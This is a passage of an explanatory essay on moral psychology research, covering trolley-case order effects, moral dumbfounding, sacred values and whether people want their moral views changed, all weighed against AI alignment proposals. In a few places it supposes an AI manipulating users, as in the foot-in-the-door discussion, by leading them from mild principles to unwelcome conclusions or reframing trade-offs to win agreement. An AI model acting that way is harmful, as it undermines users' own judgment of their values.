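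The effect on principles did not replicate. This time 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing it second. The earlier result may still be right, because only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to those of the original study, too few for a fair comparison. The principles people endorse may also depend on the details of the scenario they read. Among philosophers who read a version of Push in which the man falls through a trapdoor, 32 percent said that harming someone face to face was morally *better* than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who read about the shove. The influence of order on verdicts is well supported, but it is still unclear whether order also influences principles.

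Moral views are path-dependent if they depend on how a person reached them as well as on where the person started. Suppose two people with identical dispositions consider the trolley cases in opposite orders. One condemns both acts. The other approves of Switch, rejects Push and adopts the doctrine of double effect, which reconciles the two verdicts. Both are now consistent, and neither has made a logical error. An AI trying to work out what either would think after reflection would have to choose an order for the cases, and the dispositions they share would not determine which order to use.

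The experiments support a weaker kind of path dependence than this. About three quarters of the philosophers in the 2015 study already knew the trolley problem, yet the order of cases in the questionnaire still shifted their views, which suggests that their first encounter with the problem had not fixed them. The order of cases may therefore sway people only temporarily, and a later order may sway them back. Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected each person's answers in a single sitting, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted. But even a brief influence could have lasting results if an AI recorded someone's views at the end of a conversation and acted on them for years.

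### Using inconsistency to change people

In the late 1960s the psychologist Milton Rokeach used people's inconsistencies to persuade them, a technique he called self-confrontation. He had students rank 18 values by importance, then showed them that earlier students had put freedom near the top and equality much lower. He told them this meant that students valued freedom for themselves but not for others. He added that the gap was widest among opponents of civil rights, and left the students to compare their own rankings with these results. Rokeach reported that they tended to rank equality higher afterwards, that the change was still detectable more than a year later, and that they were more likely than a control group to respond to a letter from a civil rights organisation.

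Ranking freedom above equality is inconsistent only if a person also accepts Rokeach's interpretation of the ranking and thinks of themselves as fair-minded. Students could have relieved the discomfort by rejecting the interpretation, or by deciding that they were less egalitarian than they had supposed. Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, set out to test the hypothesis that self-confrontation can move values only in a direction that protects or raises self-esteem. If that is right, people keep whichever belief lets them think well of themselves, and pointing out an inconsistency appeals to their vanity. The result may be admirable when the value is equality, but people can also base their self-image on worse values.

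Rokeach and his colleagues later tried the method on television. *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes a half-hour programme broadcast in 1979 on the main commercial channels in part of Washington State, but not in a comparison city. It reports that people who watched without interruption changed their values and, weeks later, gave more money to related causes than people who had not watched. But viewers chose whether to tune in and keep watching, and those who sit through a programme about values may be more generous to begin with.

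Attempts to repeat the original experiment had mixed results. In one, the experimenter replaced freedom with happiness in Rokeach's argument. Students still gave equality more importance over the following six weeks, but their attitudes to civil rights did not become more favourable. When the experimenter also replaced civil rights with labour unions, nothing changed. In another experiment, a near-exact copy of Rokeach's procedure did not raise the importance of equality significantly more than a control condition did. A version based on a different kind of inconsistency succeeded, but its effect on behaviour was not significant. *Genetically Modified Foods, Personal Values, Perceptions of Morality* tried self-confrontation with a newer theory of values and found scattered changes, but people's overall value orientation stayed the same. Self-confrontation can probably change a single value,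 but there is little sign that it makes the rest consistent.

In *Can coherence-based interventions change dogged moral beliefs about meat-eating?*, Horne, Rottman and Lawrence (2021) studied a belief that people act on at most meals. They used "memes" that highlighted the moral similarities between pigs and dogs. These memes support the third of the four beliefs set out above and leave readers to decide which of the others to drop. Readers who like eating pork have an incentive to reject the comparison instead. Kumar and May point out in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that people who want to go on eating meat find reasons to believe that farm animals do not suffer.

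Moral arguments can still affect what people eat. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which college students studied an argument for either vegetarianism or giving to charity. The researchers paid them in dining-hall vouchers that recorded what they bought. Over the following weeks, students who had studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals, and a later study replicated the result. That argument began from a principle against causing pain without good reason, so the experiment is better evidence that principles can change behavior than that inconsistency can.

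### Does reasoning make moral views better?

A person can resolve the conflict over pigs and dogs by treating pigs better or by caring less about dogs. People who hope that consistency will improve moral views need a reason to expect the first more often than the second.

Kumar and May argue that reasoning has driven much of recent moral progress, including the growing acceptance of gay people. Many straight people discovered that a friend or relative they admired was gay. They saw nothing wrong with that person, and concluded that there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. Kumar and May also describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation notorious for picketing military funerals. She left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter questioned the inconsistencies in her beliefs. By her account, their friendliness made her willing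 to listen, but she might never have changed her mind without their arguments.

On their view, even the order effects are a form of reasoning. People who have condemned Push see that Switch is similar and condemn it too. Treating like cases alike is reasonable, but this does not explain why people who first approve of Switch so rarely go on to approve of Push.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Their main target is Kumar and Campbell's theory, whose general claim about consistency reasoning rests on three papers about order effects in trolley problems. None of these papers measured consistency reasoning, and there are other explanations for their results. For example, the causal structure of the first case may stay in people's minds and affect how they see the second.

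Rehren and Blunden also consider the effects too small. In the 2012 study, seeing Push first changed the average rating of Switch by half a point on a seven-point scale. In the 2015 study, the average changed by a full point, from mildly good to roughly neutral. Going from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust is a much larger change. Small shifts could add up to a large one, but only if they last and people reason about moral questions fairly often. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that establishes either condition.

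They are equally doubtful about the historical examples. Showing that reasoning reduced hostility to gay people would require evidence that the same individuals learned new facts and then changed their moral views. It would also require ruling out anything that could have caused both changes, such as education or pressure to conform. Surveys of whole populations cannot establish this. Research on contact between social groups suggests a rival explanation for the case of the gay friend, since contact seems to reduce prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and encouraging empathy, and less by increasing knowledge.

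Kumar and May answer critics of this kind by broadening what counts as reasoning. They say it is often unconscious, happens between people as much as within them, and can take years to overturn a belief. This fits Phelps-Roper's story better than the idea that an argument persuaded her on the spot. It also makes the theory harder to test, because slow, partly unconscious reasoning that works through friends looks much like social influence from the outside.

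Rehren and Blunden make the stronger case about history. They are a little too skeptical that changes in moral views persist, since the revised principle in Horne and colleagues' experiments lasted for six hours, and Rokeach reported changes that lasted more than a year. But in those studies an experimenter presented the conflict to participants, and in Rokeach's case also indicated which side they ought to favor. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what people do with the inconsistencies they come across in ordinary life.

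Campbell and Kumar expect consistency to improve people's moral views only when people also have accurate beliefs about the world, including how others live and what they suffer. Someone who wrongly believes that pigs feel very little can make their views about pigs and dogs perfectly consistent without making pigs any better off.

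## What does it show when people cannot give reasons for a moral judgment?

The people who judged pigs and dogs differently had several beliefs to weigh against each other, but sometimes a person has only the judgment itself. They are sure that an act is wrong, and they still think so after someone rebuts every reason they offer, though they cannot say why. Psychologists call this *moral dumbfounding*. One could conclude that an AI should correct such judgments, because they are mistakes that a more thoughtful version of the person would drop. One could also conclude that it should leave them alone, because people cling to them and would resent anyone who took them away.

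### The original interviews

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) gave the phenomenon its name. The researchers interviewed students at the University of Virginia about stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In one, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and feel closer for having kept the secret. In another, a laboratory assistant cooks and eats some flesh from a donated corpse that was about to be discarded. For comparison, the students also discussed a story with interests to argue about on both sides, in which a man called Heinz steals an overpriced drug that might save his dying wife.

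When a student condemned one of the harmless acts, the interviewer played devil's advocate. If the student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer brought up the contraception. If the student said that the pair would suffer, the interviewer replied that no harm had been done, and added that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. Jonathan Haidt described the results in *Jonathan Haidt* (2005), an interview with the philosopher Tamler Sommers. Students who lost one reason gave another, and when they had none left, some laughed nervously and said they just knew it was wrong. The share of students who thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent by the end.

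Students admitted to having no reason, or simply declared the act wrong, more often for the taboo stories than for Heinz. But the final sample was 30 people, and McHugh (2018) points out in the thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that the researchers never reported how many people they considered dumbfounded or which answers would qualify. Psychologists usually call the study unpublished, although Lund University issued it as a 29-page departmental report. It never went through peer review, yet for well over a decade it was almost the only direct evidence for a phenomenon that was reshaping moral psychology.

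In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews and recorded admissions of having no reason at a rate of 17 percent and bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" at 9 percent. In a computer version, 20 percent of a college sample and 16 percent of an online sample admitted to having no reason. Including bare declarations raised the figures to 32 and 24 percent. The effect is therefore real in some sense, but its size depends heavily on whether "it's just wrong" counts as a reason.

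### Did people really have no reasons?

Readers don't have to believe the story's assurances that Julie and Mark came to no harm. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found these assurances, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

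The researchers then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students. Twenty-one disapproved of the act, and none of those who heard the rebuttal changed their minds, but they did withdraw their reasons. The average number of reasons they picked from a list fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 still doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers asked 17 of them about this mismatch, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

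Some of these reasons survived the rebuttal. A person who condemns drunk driving need not reconsider on hearing that the driver got home safely, because they objected to the risk. Julie and Mark took a risk too. Ten students also said that incest was wrong in itself, a reason that the absence of harm does not rebut, yet seven of those ten later declared themselves dumbfounded. The interview changed what students were willing to say much more than what they believed. An AI that rebutted a user's reasons one by one and treated the user's silence as agreement would learn very little about the user's values.

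In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over a semester and applied a stricter test. They treated a student as lacking reasons only if the student believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four reversed her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

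This test requires much more than being unable to give a reason. A person who says "this is wrong and I can't explain why" has not contradicted themselves. The students who met the test and personally condemned the act did contradict themselves, because they believed that harmless acts are not wrong, that this act was harmless, and that it was wrong. Dumbfounding is therefore a moral inconsistency only when the person also accepts a principle that rules the judgment out. Even then, the two students who revised their views did so in opposite directions.

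McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or rationalizations* that people will agree with reasons that had nothing to do with their judgment. They imagine a man, Pat, who turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend John remembers that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" The crowding is a reason not to swim, but it did not cause Pat's decision. Similarly, a student who agrees that incest might damage a family may have condemned it on other grounds.

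McHugh and colleagues applied Royzman's exclusion rule to 723 people across three online studies. Of the 183 who ended up seeing nothing wrong with Julie and Mark's behaviour, the rule excluded 98 because they had a reason to condemn it. Since they had not condemned it, the reason was evidently not deciding their verdict. McHugh and colleagues then excluded people only if they had both agreed with a reason and stated it in their own words, which removed 11 of the 183. Later, people who gave the belief about harm as a reason were excluded only if they also applied it consistently to other risky activities, such as boxing and contact sports. In the largest study, of 502 people, 88 said the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. After all the exclusions, 69 of them remained, or 14 percent of the sample. Royzman's rule allowed 84 people, nine of whom were dumbfounded.

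The reply shows that Royzman's rule counts too many people as having reasons, but the replacement probably counts too few. Someone can condemn incest because of the harm it risks and still accept boxing, where both fighters have agreed to a familiar risk. Requiring people to state a reason unprompted also assumes that anyone who struggles to put a reason into words doesn't have one. Still, nearly a fifth of participants in an online survey admitted to having no reason, and social pressure can't easily explain all of those admissions, since there was no interviewer to placate. Dumbfounding seems to be real, but a good deal less common than the original study led psychologists to think.

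### Dumbfounding outside the West

All of this evidence came from Western or mostly Western samples. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the computer version to participants from China, India, and a mixture of countries mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. Participants rated an act from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right) and read three rebuttals of common objections to it. They then read a defence of the act and chose whether to say that there was nothing wrong with it, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could provide a valid reason. Only the second answer counted as dumbfounded. This measure is conservative because it leaves out bare declarations.

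| Dumbfounded answers | Chinese sample (42 people) | Indian sample (181) | Mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals the drug | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Julie and Mark | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Eating human flesh | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | not used | not used | 9% |
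| Eating the family dog | not used | not used | 16% |
| At least one story | 50% | 49% | 39% |

A further 123 Chinese students read only the story about eating human flesh, and 38 percent of them gave the dumbfounded answer.

The figures in the bottom row are high partly because each person had up to four chances to be dumbfounded. On any one story, most people either gave a reason or saw nothing wrong. The percentages for the third sample are slightly too low because they include people who skipped a story. Among those who answered, the rates ranged from about 10 to 23 percent.

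The low figure for the broken promise is misleading for another reason. In that story, a man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't. Most participants ended up seeing nothing wrong with this, so few could be dumbfounded. Of the 66 who still called it wrong, 22 (a third) could not think of a reason, compared with about a quarter for eating the dog and a fifth for Heinz.

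The rebuttals hardly changed the average ratings. No story's average changed significantly in the Chinese or Indian samples. In the third sample, only the average for the broken-promise story did, rising from 3.9 (about neutral) to 4.4 (slightly favourable). These averages include all participants, so they do not show how firmly the dumbfounded ones held their views. They can also hide changes, since the number of Indian participants who rated Julie and Mark's behaviour as acceptable rose from 22 to 35 without a significant change in the average.

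The results show that dumbfounding also occurs outside the West, but they cannot show where it is more common. The researchers used convenience samples, mostly of students, graduates and their acquaintances. The Indian and Middle Eastern samples answered in English. For the third sample, the researchers also replaced the stories about incest and cannibalism with those about the promise and the dog, to avoid causing offence.

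### Why people run out of reasons

Haidt thinks people see an act as wrong much as they see a face as beautiful, and reason about it afterwards. In his interview with Sommers, he compares reasoning to a press secretary who defends a president's policy without having had any say in it. On this view, people keep their judgment when their reasons are rebutted because they never based it on those reasons.

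If finding reasons is separate from making a judgment, distracting people should make it harder. Butterfill's lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Björklund that a distracting task increased dumbfounding without changing people's judgments. A later preregistered experiment, McHugh, McGann and colleagues' *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), also found that distraction can make people less likely to give reasons, although the result for the incest story was unclear. This is decent evidence that producing reasons takes effort, but weak evidence about where the judgment came from, since people can also struggle to recall reasons that once persuaded them.

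The main rival explanation is that people have reasons they don't express. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive intact were much more likely to condemn them, and disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers took this doubt into account. But people may also infer harm because they already think an act is wrong, so the correlation alone does not show which came first. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) addressed this problem in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* by drawing people's attention to harms that could have occurred but did not. People then judged the acts more harshly, so at least some were responding to risk.

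McHugh and colleagues favour a third account, in which people learn what counts as wrong the way they learn other categories, through repeated use. If a colleague passes on something he was told in confidence, you might change the subject and tell him less in future. You would be treating gossip as wrong without saying so or giving a reason. With taboos, this may be the only practice people get, because nobody discusses them. For example, in 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and did not address its arguments.

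This account predicts that dumbfounding should occur for many kinds of act and in many populations, and it does. But almost any rate above zero would satisfy that prediction. People can also talk openly about theft and killing, yet participants were dumbfounded about Heinz and the trolley too. In the Indian sample, the trolley story had the highest rate, although participants who chose "I can't think of a reason" could surely have thought of the man's death. They may have meant that they had no reason good enough to answer the rebuttals, in which case the measure partly records who feels they have lost an argument.

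The three explanations are compatible, and each may be right about some people. McHugh and colleagues accept that a person can start with an explicit rule and apply it so often that the judgment becomes automatic. An observer could not easily distinguish that judgment from one that never had a reason behind it.

### Should people drop judgments they cannot defend?

Psychologists have often treated dumbfounding as a defect. McHugh and colleagues hope that understanding it will help society to "confront and reduce" it. Their concern is reasonable in public debate, where a legislator who wants to forbid something owes other people a reason. But a person who cannot give a reason for a moral judgment is not necessarily mistaken.

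If the judgment rests on reasons the person has forgotten or can't articulate, dropping it would discard something they had learned. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks, and nobody concludes that the sentence must be fine. The interviews are also unbalanced, because the interviewer has prepared rebuttals and the person being interviewed may never have thought about the subject before.

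A chain of reasons also has to end somewhere. When Haidt told Sommers that people should take care of those they have authority over, Sommers asked what made that true. Haidt tried a few answers and said he felt like "the subject of one of my own dumbfounding experiments". He finally said that nothing makes it true and that it grows out of who we are. An AI that deleted every judgment its user could not support with a further reason would delete Haidt's judgment, along with most of what people consider basic to morality. Reflective equilibrium, by contrast, lets people start from judgments they cannot defend.

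Running out of reasons can still be a useful warning. Sommers opens the interview with an imagined opponent of same-sex marriage who tries one reason after another and ends with "it's just wrong". Such a person has good reason to ask where the conviction came from, especially since the harm falls on other people. But people can be unable to give reasons for a sound moral instinct as well as for a prejudice. Telling the two apart requires knowing what produced the judgment and what would follow from abandoning it, and the dumbfounding experiments were not designed to find out either.

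### Would people resent losing them?

Participants who kept a judgment after losing every argument for it did not thereby show that they cared about it or would object to an AI that removed it. The experimenters asked whether they still thought the act was wrong, but not whether they wanted to go on thinking so. People sometimes keep states of mind they would happily be rid of. Someone who is afraid of flying, for example, stays afraid after hearing the safety statistics, and may pay for a course to cure the fear.

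The participants' reported feelings don't settle the matter either. Haidt told Sommers that some people became flustered, while others were what his colleague Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded", and that most people are not particularly bothered by lacking reasons for their moral judgments. People who are not bothered have little motive to seek a correction, but they might not object to one. McHugh and colleagues asked participants how irritated they were, and the average ratings ranged from about 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, depending on the story. These averages include everyone who took part, not just the dumbfounded, and people may have been irritated by the questions rather than by any threat to their views.

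There is some evidence that people dislike admitting they have no reason. In the 2017 interviews, people who gave dumbfounded answers were silent for longer, expressed more doubt and made more attempts to find a reason. They might welcome an AI that helped them find one, but refuse an AI that offered to remove the judgment. However, a person struggling to justify a conviction may accept whatever principle an AI suggests as quickly as Pat agreed when John mentioned the crowd. The AI would then have a neat account of the person's values that the person sincerely agreed with, but it would be based on reasons that had never influenced them.

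## Do people want their moral views changed or put in order?

The dumbfounding researchers did not ask participants whether they wanted to keep the judgments they could not defend. Other psychologists have asked people what they would like to change about themselves, but mostly about character traits such as kindness and honesty. The answers don't by themselves show whether people want their moral views changed, because someone can want to be more honest without wanting different views about honesty.

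Imagine a woman who thinks lying is wrong but tells quite a few lies. She might want to lie less, and so live up to the standards she already has. She might want consistent standards, because she has noticed that she forgives her own white lies and resents her sister's. Or she might want different standards, perhaps because she thinks she is too hard on people who lie out of kindness. She can want any one of these without the others. An app that reminded her to tell the truth would help her lie less without changing her views about lying, but the alignment proposals are concerned with her views.

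### Wanting to behave better

Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people to rate themselves on moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, and on traits less relevant to morality, such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, and to say how much they wanted to change on each. Another 958 people who knew the participants well answered the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in the moral traits than in the others, even after the researchers adjusted for the person's current level of each trait.

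The contrast was sharper when participants had to choose the three changes they most wanted. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that in one of the two samples, 48 percent chose becoming less anxious and 44 percent becoming less depressed. Only 9 percent chose becoming more compassionate, and 3 percent becoming more moral in general. If people had picked at random from the 21 options, each would have appeared on about 14 percent of the lists. Participants' friends and relatives had similar priorities for them, even though the friends and relatives stood to benefit if participants became more honest or considerate.

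Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, surveyed 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 good qualities. On average, people wanted more of every quality, though they wanted some more than others, so their weaker interest in moral improvement is mostly not indifference. About a thousand of the German speakers then chose one quality to work on for eight weeks, from the five they had most wanted to increase. Sixteen percent chose self-control, 3 percent honesty, 1 percent kindness and fewer than 1 percent fairness. These people had signed up for a programme that promised to make them happier, which may have affected their choices, but the English speakers had not, and their wishes followed much the same pattern. In both samples, people were less keen to increase the more moral qualities, but this tendency disappeared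 once the researchers controlled for how closely each quality was associated with well-being.

Berman and Sun's *What's in It for Me?* (2025) tested several explanations in four studies of people in the UK. Participants wanted less moral improvement because they believed they were already highly moral and expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. They did not think that becoming more moral would make them worse off. They also did not seem to neglect moral traits because they thought these were harder to change, or because they thought changing them would affect the rest of their personality too much or too little. In London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, Berman adds that people think it very bad to fall below a certain moral level but feel no obligation to rise above it.

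It is hard to say whether people are right to think themselves moral enough. In *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019), Schwitzgebel notes that Sun and Goodwin's participants barely agreed with their friends and relatives about how moral the participants were. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.10 in the two samples, neither statistically significant, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for most non-moral traits. He thinks this supports his view that people's opinions of their own moral character have little to do with their actual character. But the friends and relatives gave average ratings of about 4.5 out of 5, higher than the participants gave themselves. When nearly everyone is rated close to the maximum, the ratings vary little from person to person, and that alone would weaken the correlation.

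People can name a moral improvement they want to make when asked. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. The most common answers were to become more compassionate, less reactive and more honest, and people more often wanted to do more good than to do less harm. Expecting the change to improve their own well-being best predicted how motivated they were to make it. In an interview for Washington University in St. Louis's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, Sun said that nearly half of the respondents in one study were most motivated to change for their own sake, compared with 16 percent for the sake of their immediate family.

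The question was open-ended, so participants could have said that they wanted to work out what they thought about abortion, or to stop judging their friends by a double standard. Instead, the most common answers were about living up to standards they already accepted. But the researchers asked what would make participants more moral, which naturally brings conduct to mind, so the answers are only weak evidence that people don't care about the state of their moral views. The importance of well-being may be stronger evidence. Becoming calmer or kinder has obvious rewards, but it is not clear what most people would expect to gain from more coherent views about, say, the ethics of promising.

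### Wanting to be consistent

In 1995 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and two colleagues published the Preference for Consistency scale, a questionnaire that measures how much people value consistency. Respondents answer, for example, whether they want people who know them to be able to predict what they will do, whether they like to do things the same way each time, and whether they want their friends to be predictable. Scores vary a good deal. The researchers found that several well-known effects, which psychologists had attributed to a general human need for consistency, appeared in people with high scores but not in those with low ones.

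One of these effects is the "foot in the door", in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, note that a strong preference for consistency can make this tactic more effective. An AI could lead someone with that preference by getting them to accept a mild principle and then presenting an unwelcome conclusion as the only consistent next step.

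The preference for consistency scale mostly measures how much people like stability and reliability, including in others. In *A validation study of the preference for consistency scale* (2001), Nail and colleagues asked people to imagine that a friend had stood them up for either a good or a poor reason. People criticised the friend more when the reason was poor, and this difference was larger among high scorers. High scorers also took more offence than others even when the reason was good.

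Being predictable can conflict with having coherent moral views. If the woman who resents her sister's white lies decides to apply one standard to both of them, she has to change a judgment that her family has come to expect. A strong preference for consistency might lead her to drop the double standard or to keep judging her sister as she always has. So high scores on the scale would not show that people want an AI to make their moral views coherent. Low scores are somewhat more informative, since people who don't mind contradicting themselves from one week to the next probably don't mind holding two judgments that clash.

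Psychologists also use "moral consistency" to mean continuing to see oneself as a good person. Leach and Iyer (2023), in *Moral Improvement of Self, Social Relations, and Society*, argue that wanting this consistency does not imply wanting to improve and can work against it. People who want to keep thinking well of themselves have a reason to dismiss evidence that they have fallen short, and believing that they are already moral can make them feel entitled to behave worse. But Leach and Iyer also cite research showing that people want constructive criticism more than potential critics expect. That research was not specifically about moral views, but it suggests that designers of AI systems might underestimate how many users would want to hear about an inconsistency.

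Campbell and Kumar's account also assumes that inconsistency is unpleasant and that people change their minds to relieve the discomfort. This idea comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard version of it with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote short essays arguing for a policy that students generally oppose, usually higher tuition fees, and others wrote on a neutral topic. The researchers emphasised to some of the first group that they were free to refuse, and simply told the rest to write. According to the theory, people who freely argue against their own view can't blame anyone else for the inconsistency, so they should change their minds more than people who were told to.

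Those who were free to refuse ended up no more favourable to the policy than those who had followed instructions. Both groups felt more conflicted than people who had written on the neutral topic, at about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 1.9. They were also slightly more favourable to the policy, perhaps because their own arguments had persuaded them. But among those who had freely argued for it, the people who felt most conflicted were the least favourable afterwards. They may already have been the strongest objectors, so this doesn't rule out discomfort changing people's minds. People disliked the inconsistency, but that dislike did not appear to be what changed their views, so the experiment supports the first half of Campbell and Kumar's assumption better than the second. The experimenter had arranged a clash between belief and conduct, and people may respond differently to a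 clash between two of their own moral judgments.

### Values that people refuse to price

Putting someone's values in order can mean ranking them, or working out how much of one they would give up for another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied why people resist this. People hold some values *sacred*, meaning they refuse to weigh those values against ordinary goods such as money. Tetlock calls a choice between a sacred value and an ordinary one a *taboo trade-off*, and a choice between two sacred values a *tragic trade-off*.

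In an experiment that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could either pay for an expensive transplant to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants were outraged when he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once, as if it were wrong even to consider the price. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating longer.

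This is a problem for any system that tries to make values coherent, because coherence requires comparing them. Most people accept that hospitals have limited budgets and that speed limits are above walking pace. Both imply that saving a life is not worth unlimited money or delay. An AI could work out how much money or delay a person's opinions imply a life is worth, and show them that the amount varies from one context to another. The person might object to the calculation itself, not just the result.

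Someone can refuse to compare money with lives and still be consistent. They could hold that no amount of money is worth a life and sincerely accept the consequences, though they would find this very hard to live by. More often, people avoid thinking about the comparison. They may also accept it once someone describes it differently, for example by pointing out that the money would save other patients, which turns a taboo trade-off between money and lives into a tragic one between some lives and others. The new description may be better, because the money often would save other patients. But an adviser could also use it to persuade someone to accept a conclusion they would have rejected in plainer terms.

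The experiment was about an administrator's decision, not participants' own values, and choosing between money and a child's life is an extreme case. People might be willing to rank honesty against kindness. But the results complicate the earlier suggestion that people will more readily accept a system that points out a conflict than one that acts on it. When a value is sacred to them, some people may prefer a hospital to follow a sensible rule quietly and never tell them the price it puts on a life.

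### Changing one's moral position

People who change their moral views can face disapproval from others. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) found in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* that audiences treat a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a pragmatic one and think that people should not break it. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one of their 15 studies, in which nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who had changed position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician had originally justified their position on either moral grounds, such as justice, or practical grounds, such as cost.

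Participants rated the politicians who had abandoned a moral stance as no more courageous than those who had abandoned a practical one, and as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Even participants who agreed with the new position thought these politicians hypocritical, though slightly less so than others did. The effect was modest, and not every study found it, but it remained when the researchers combined the data from almost 6,000 participants. In one study, a leader who had changed position after a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, still seemed hypocritical but also more courageous.

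One politician in these scenarios explained that the death penalty was still a moral issue, but that nobody could ever be certain a convicted person was guilty and justice meant never risking an innocent life. Reflective equilibrium requires this kind of revision. Campbell and Kumar expect people's distrust of unpredictability in others to encourage such revisions, but it could also discourage them, since resolving an inconsistency means changing a position that others have come to rely on.

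In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, the philosopher Kyle Fritz questions how much these studies show. He argues that a sincere change of mind is not hypocrisy, but that politicians have obvious reasons to fake one. The scenarios leave out much of what people normally use to tell a sincere change from a faked one, so participants may have been suspicious of the politicians' motives without objecting to moral change. Fritz also thinks that changing their minds is fairly harmless for most individuals. Someone who reconsiders a moral view in private, with a friend or an AI, has no voters to answer to, but people who have argued for a view at work or at church may feel some of the same pressure.

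### Discovery or loss

People may also care about how changing their moral views would affect their sense of who they are. In a study by Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), participants thought that losing a widely shared moral belief, such as that murder is wrong, would change a person more than changing their mind on a controversial issue such as abortion. The inconsistencies an AI might help with are more likely to involve controversial beliefs, which people apparently regard as less essential to who they are.

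People don't see every moral change as a loss of identity. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to believe everyone has a fundamentally good "true self". When someone's behaviour changes, observers are more likely to think the new behaviour reflects the true self if they consider it morally good. When Ebenezer Scrooge becomes generous at the end of *A Christmas Carol*, readers tend to feel that he has finally become himself, not that a stranger has replaced him. Lee and Feldman later repeated the research and report support for their main hypothesis in *Reply to decision letter #372*. Researchers have also found the belief in a good true self outside the West.

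However, observers differ on what counts as good. Newman and colleagues also found that people's own moral values influence what they take to be someone else's true self. Suppose a devout man is attracted to other men but believes acting on the attraction would be wrong. Liberals are more likely to see his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief. If an AI helped him resolve the conflict by giving up the belief, a liberal friend might say it had helped him discover who he was, while a conservative friend might say it had led him away from his true self.

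This may help to explain why people in Berman and Sun's studies did not avoid moral improvement for fear of becoming someone else, even though people treat morality as central to identity. The woman who wants to lie less would become more like the person she thinks she really is. If an AI persuaded her that honesty hardly matters, she would be giving up the standard she would have used to judge the change. She might well welcome the first change and resist the second, although neither line of research tested this directly.

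This distinction is harder to draw in practice, because trying to behave better can change a person's standards. *Moral Migration* measured people's empathy and moral values each week for 15 weeks. Most wanted to become more empathic, especially by getting better at seeing things from other people's points of view. Those who wanted this tended to gain empathy faster than those who did not. Their moral values also shifted towards those typical of liberals, which put more weight on protecting individuals and treating them fairly. The study did not assign anyone to want more empathy, so something else about these people could have caused both changes. But if the link is causal, someone who asked an AI to help them become more understanding could end up with different moral views without having asked for them.

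## Would people accept the verdict of an idealised process of reflection?

People who don't want anyone to change their moral views might still accept the outcome of a process they trust, as many voters accept the result of a referendum they lost. The alignment proposals depend on this kind of acceptance, because nobody can know in advance what people would conclude after long, well-informed reflection.

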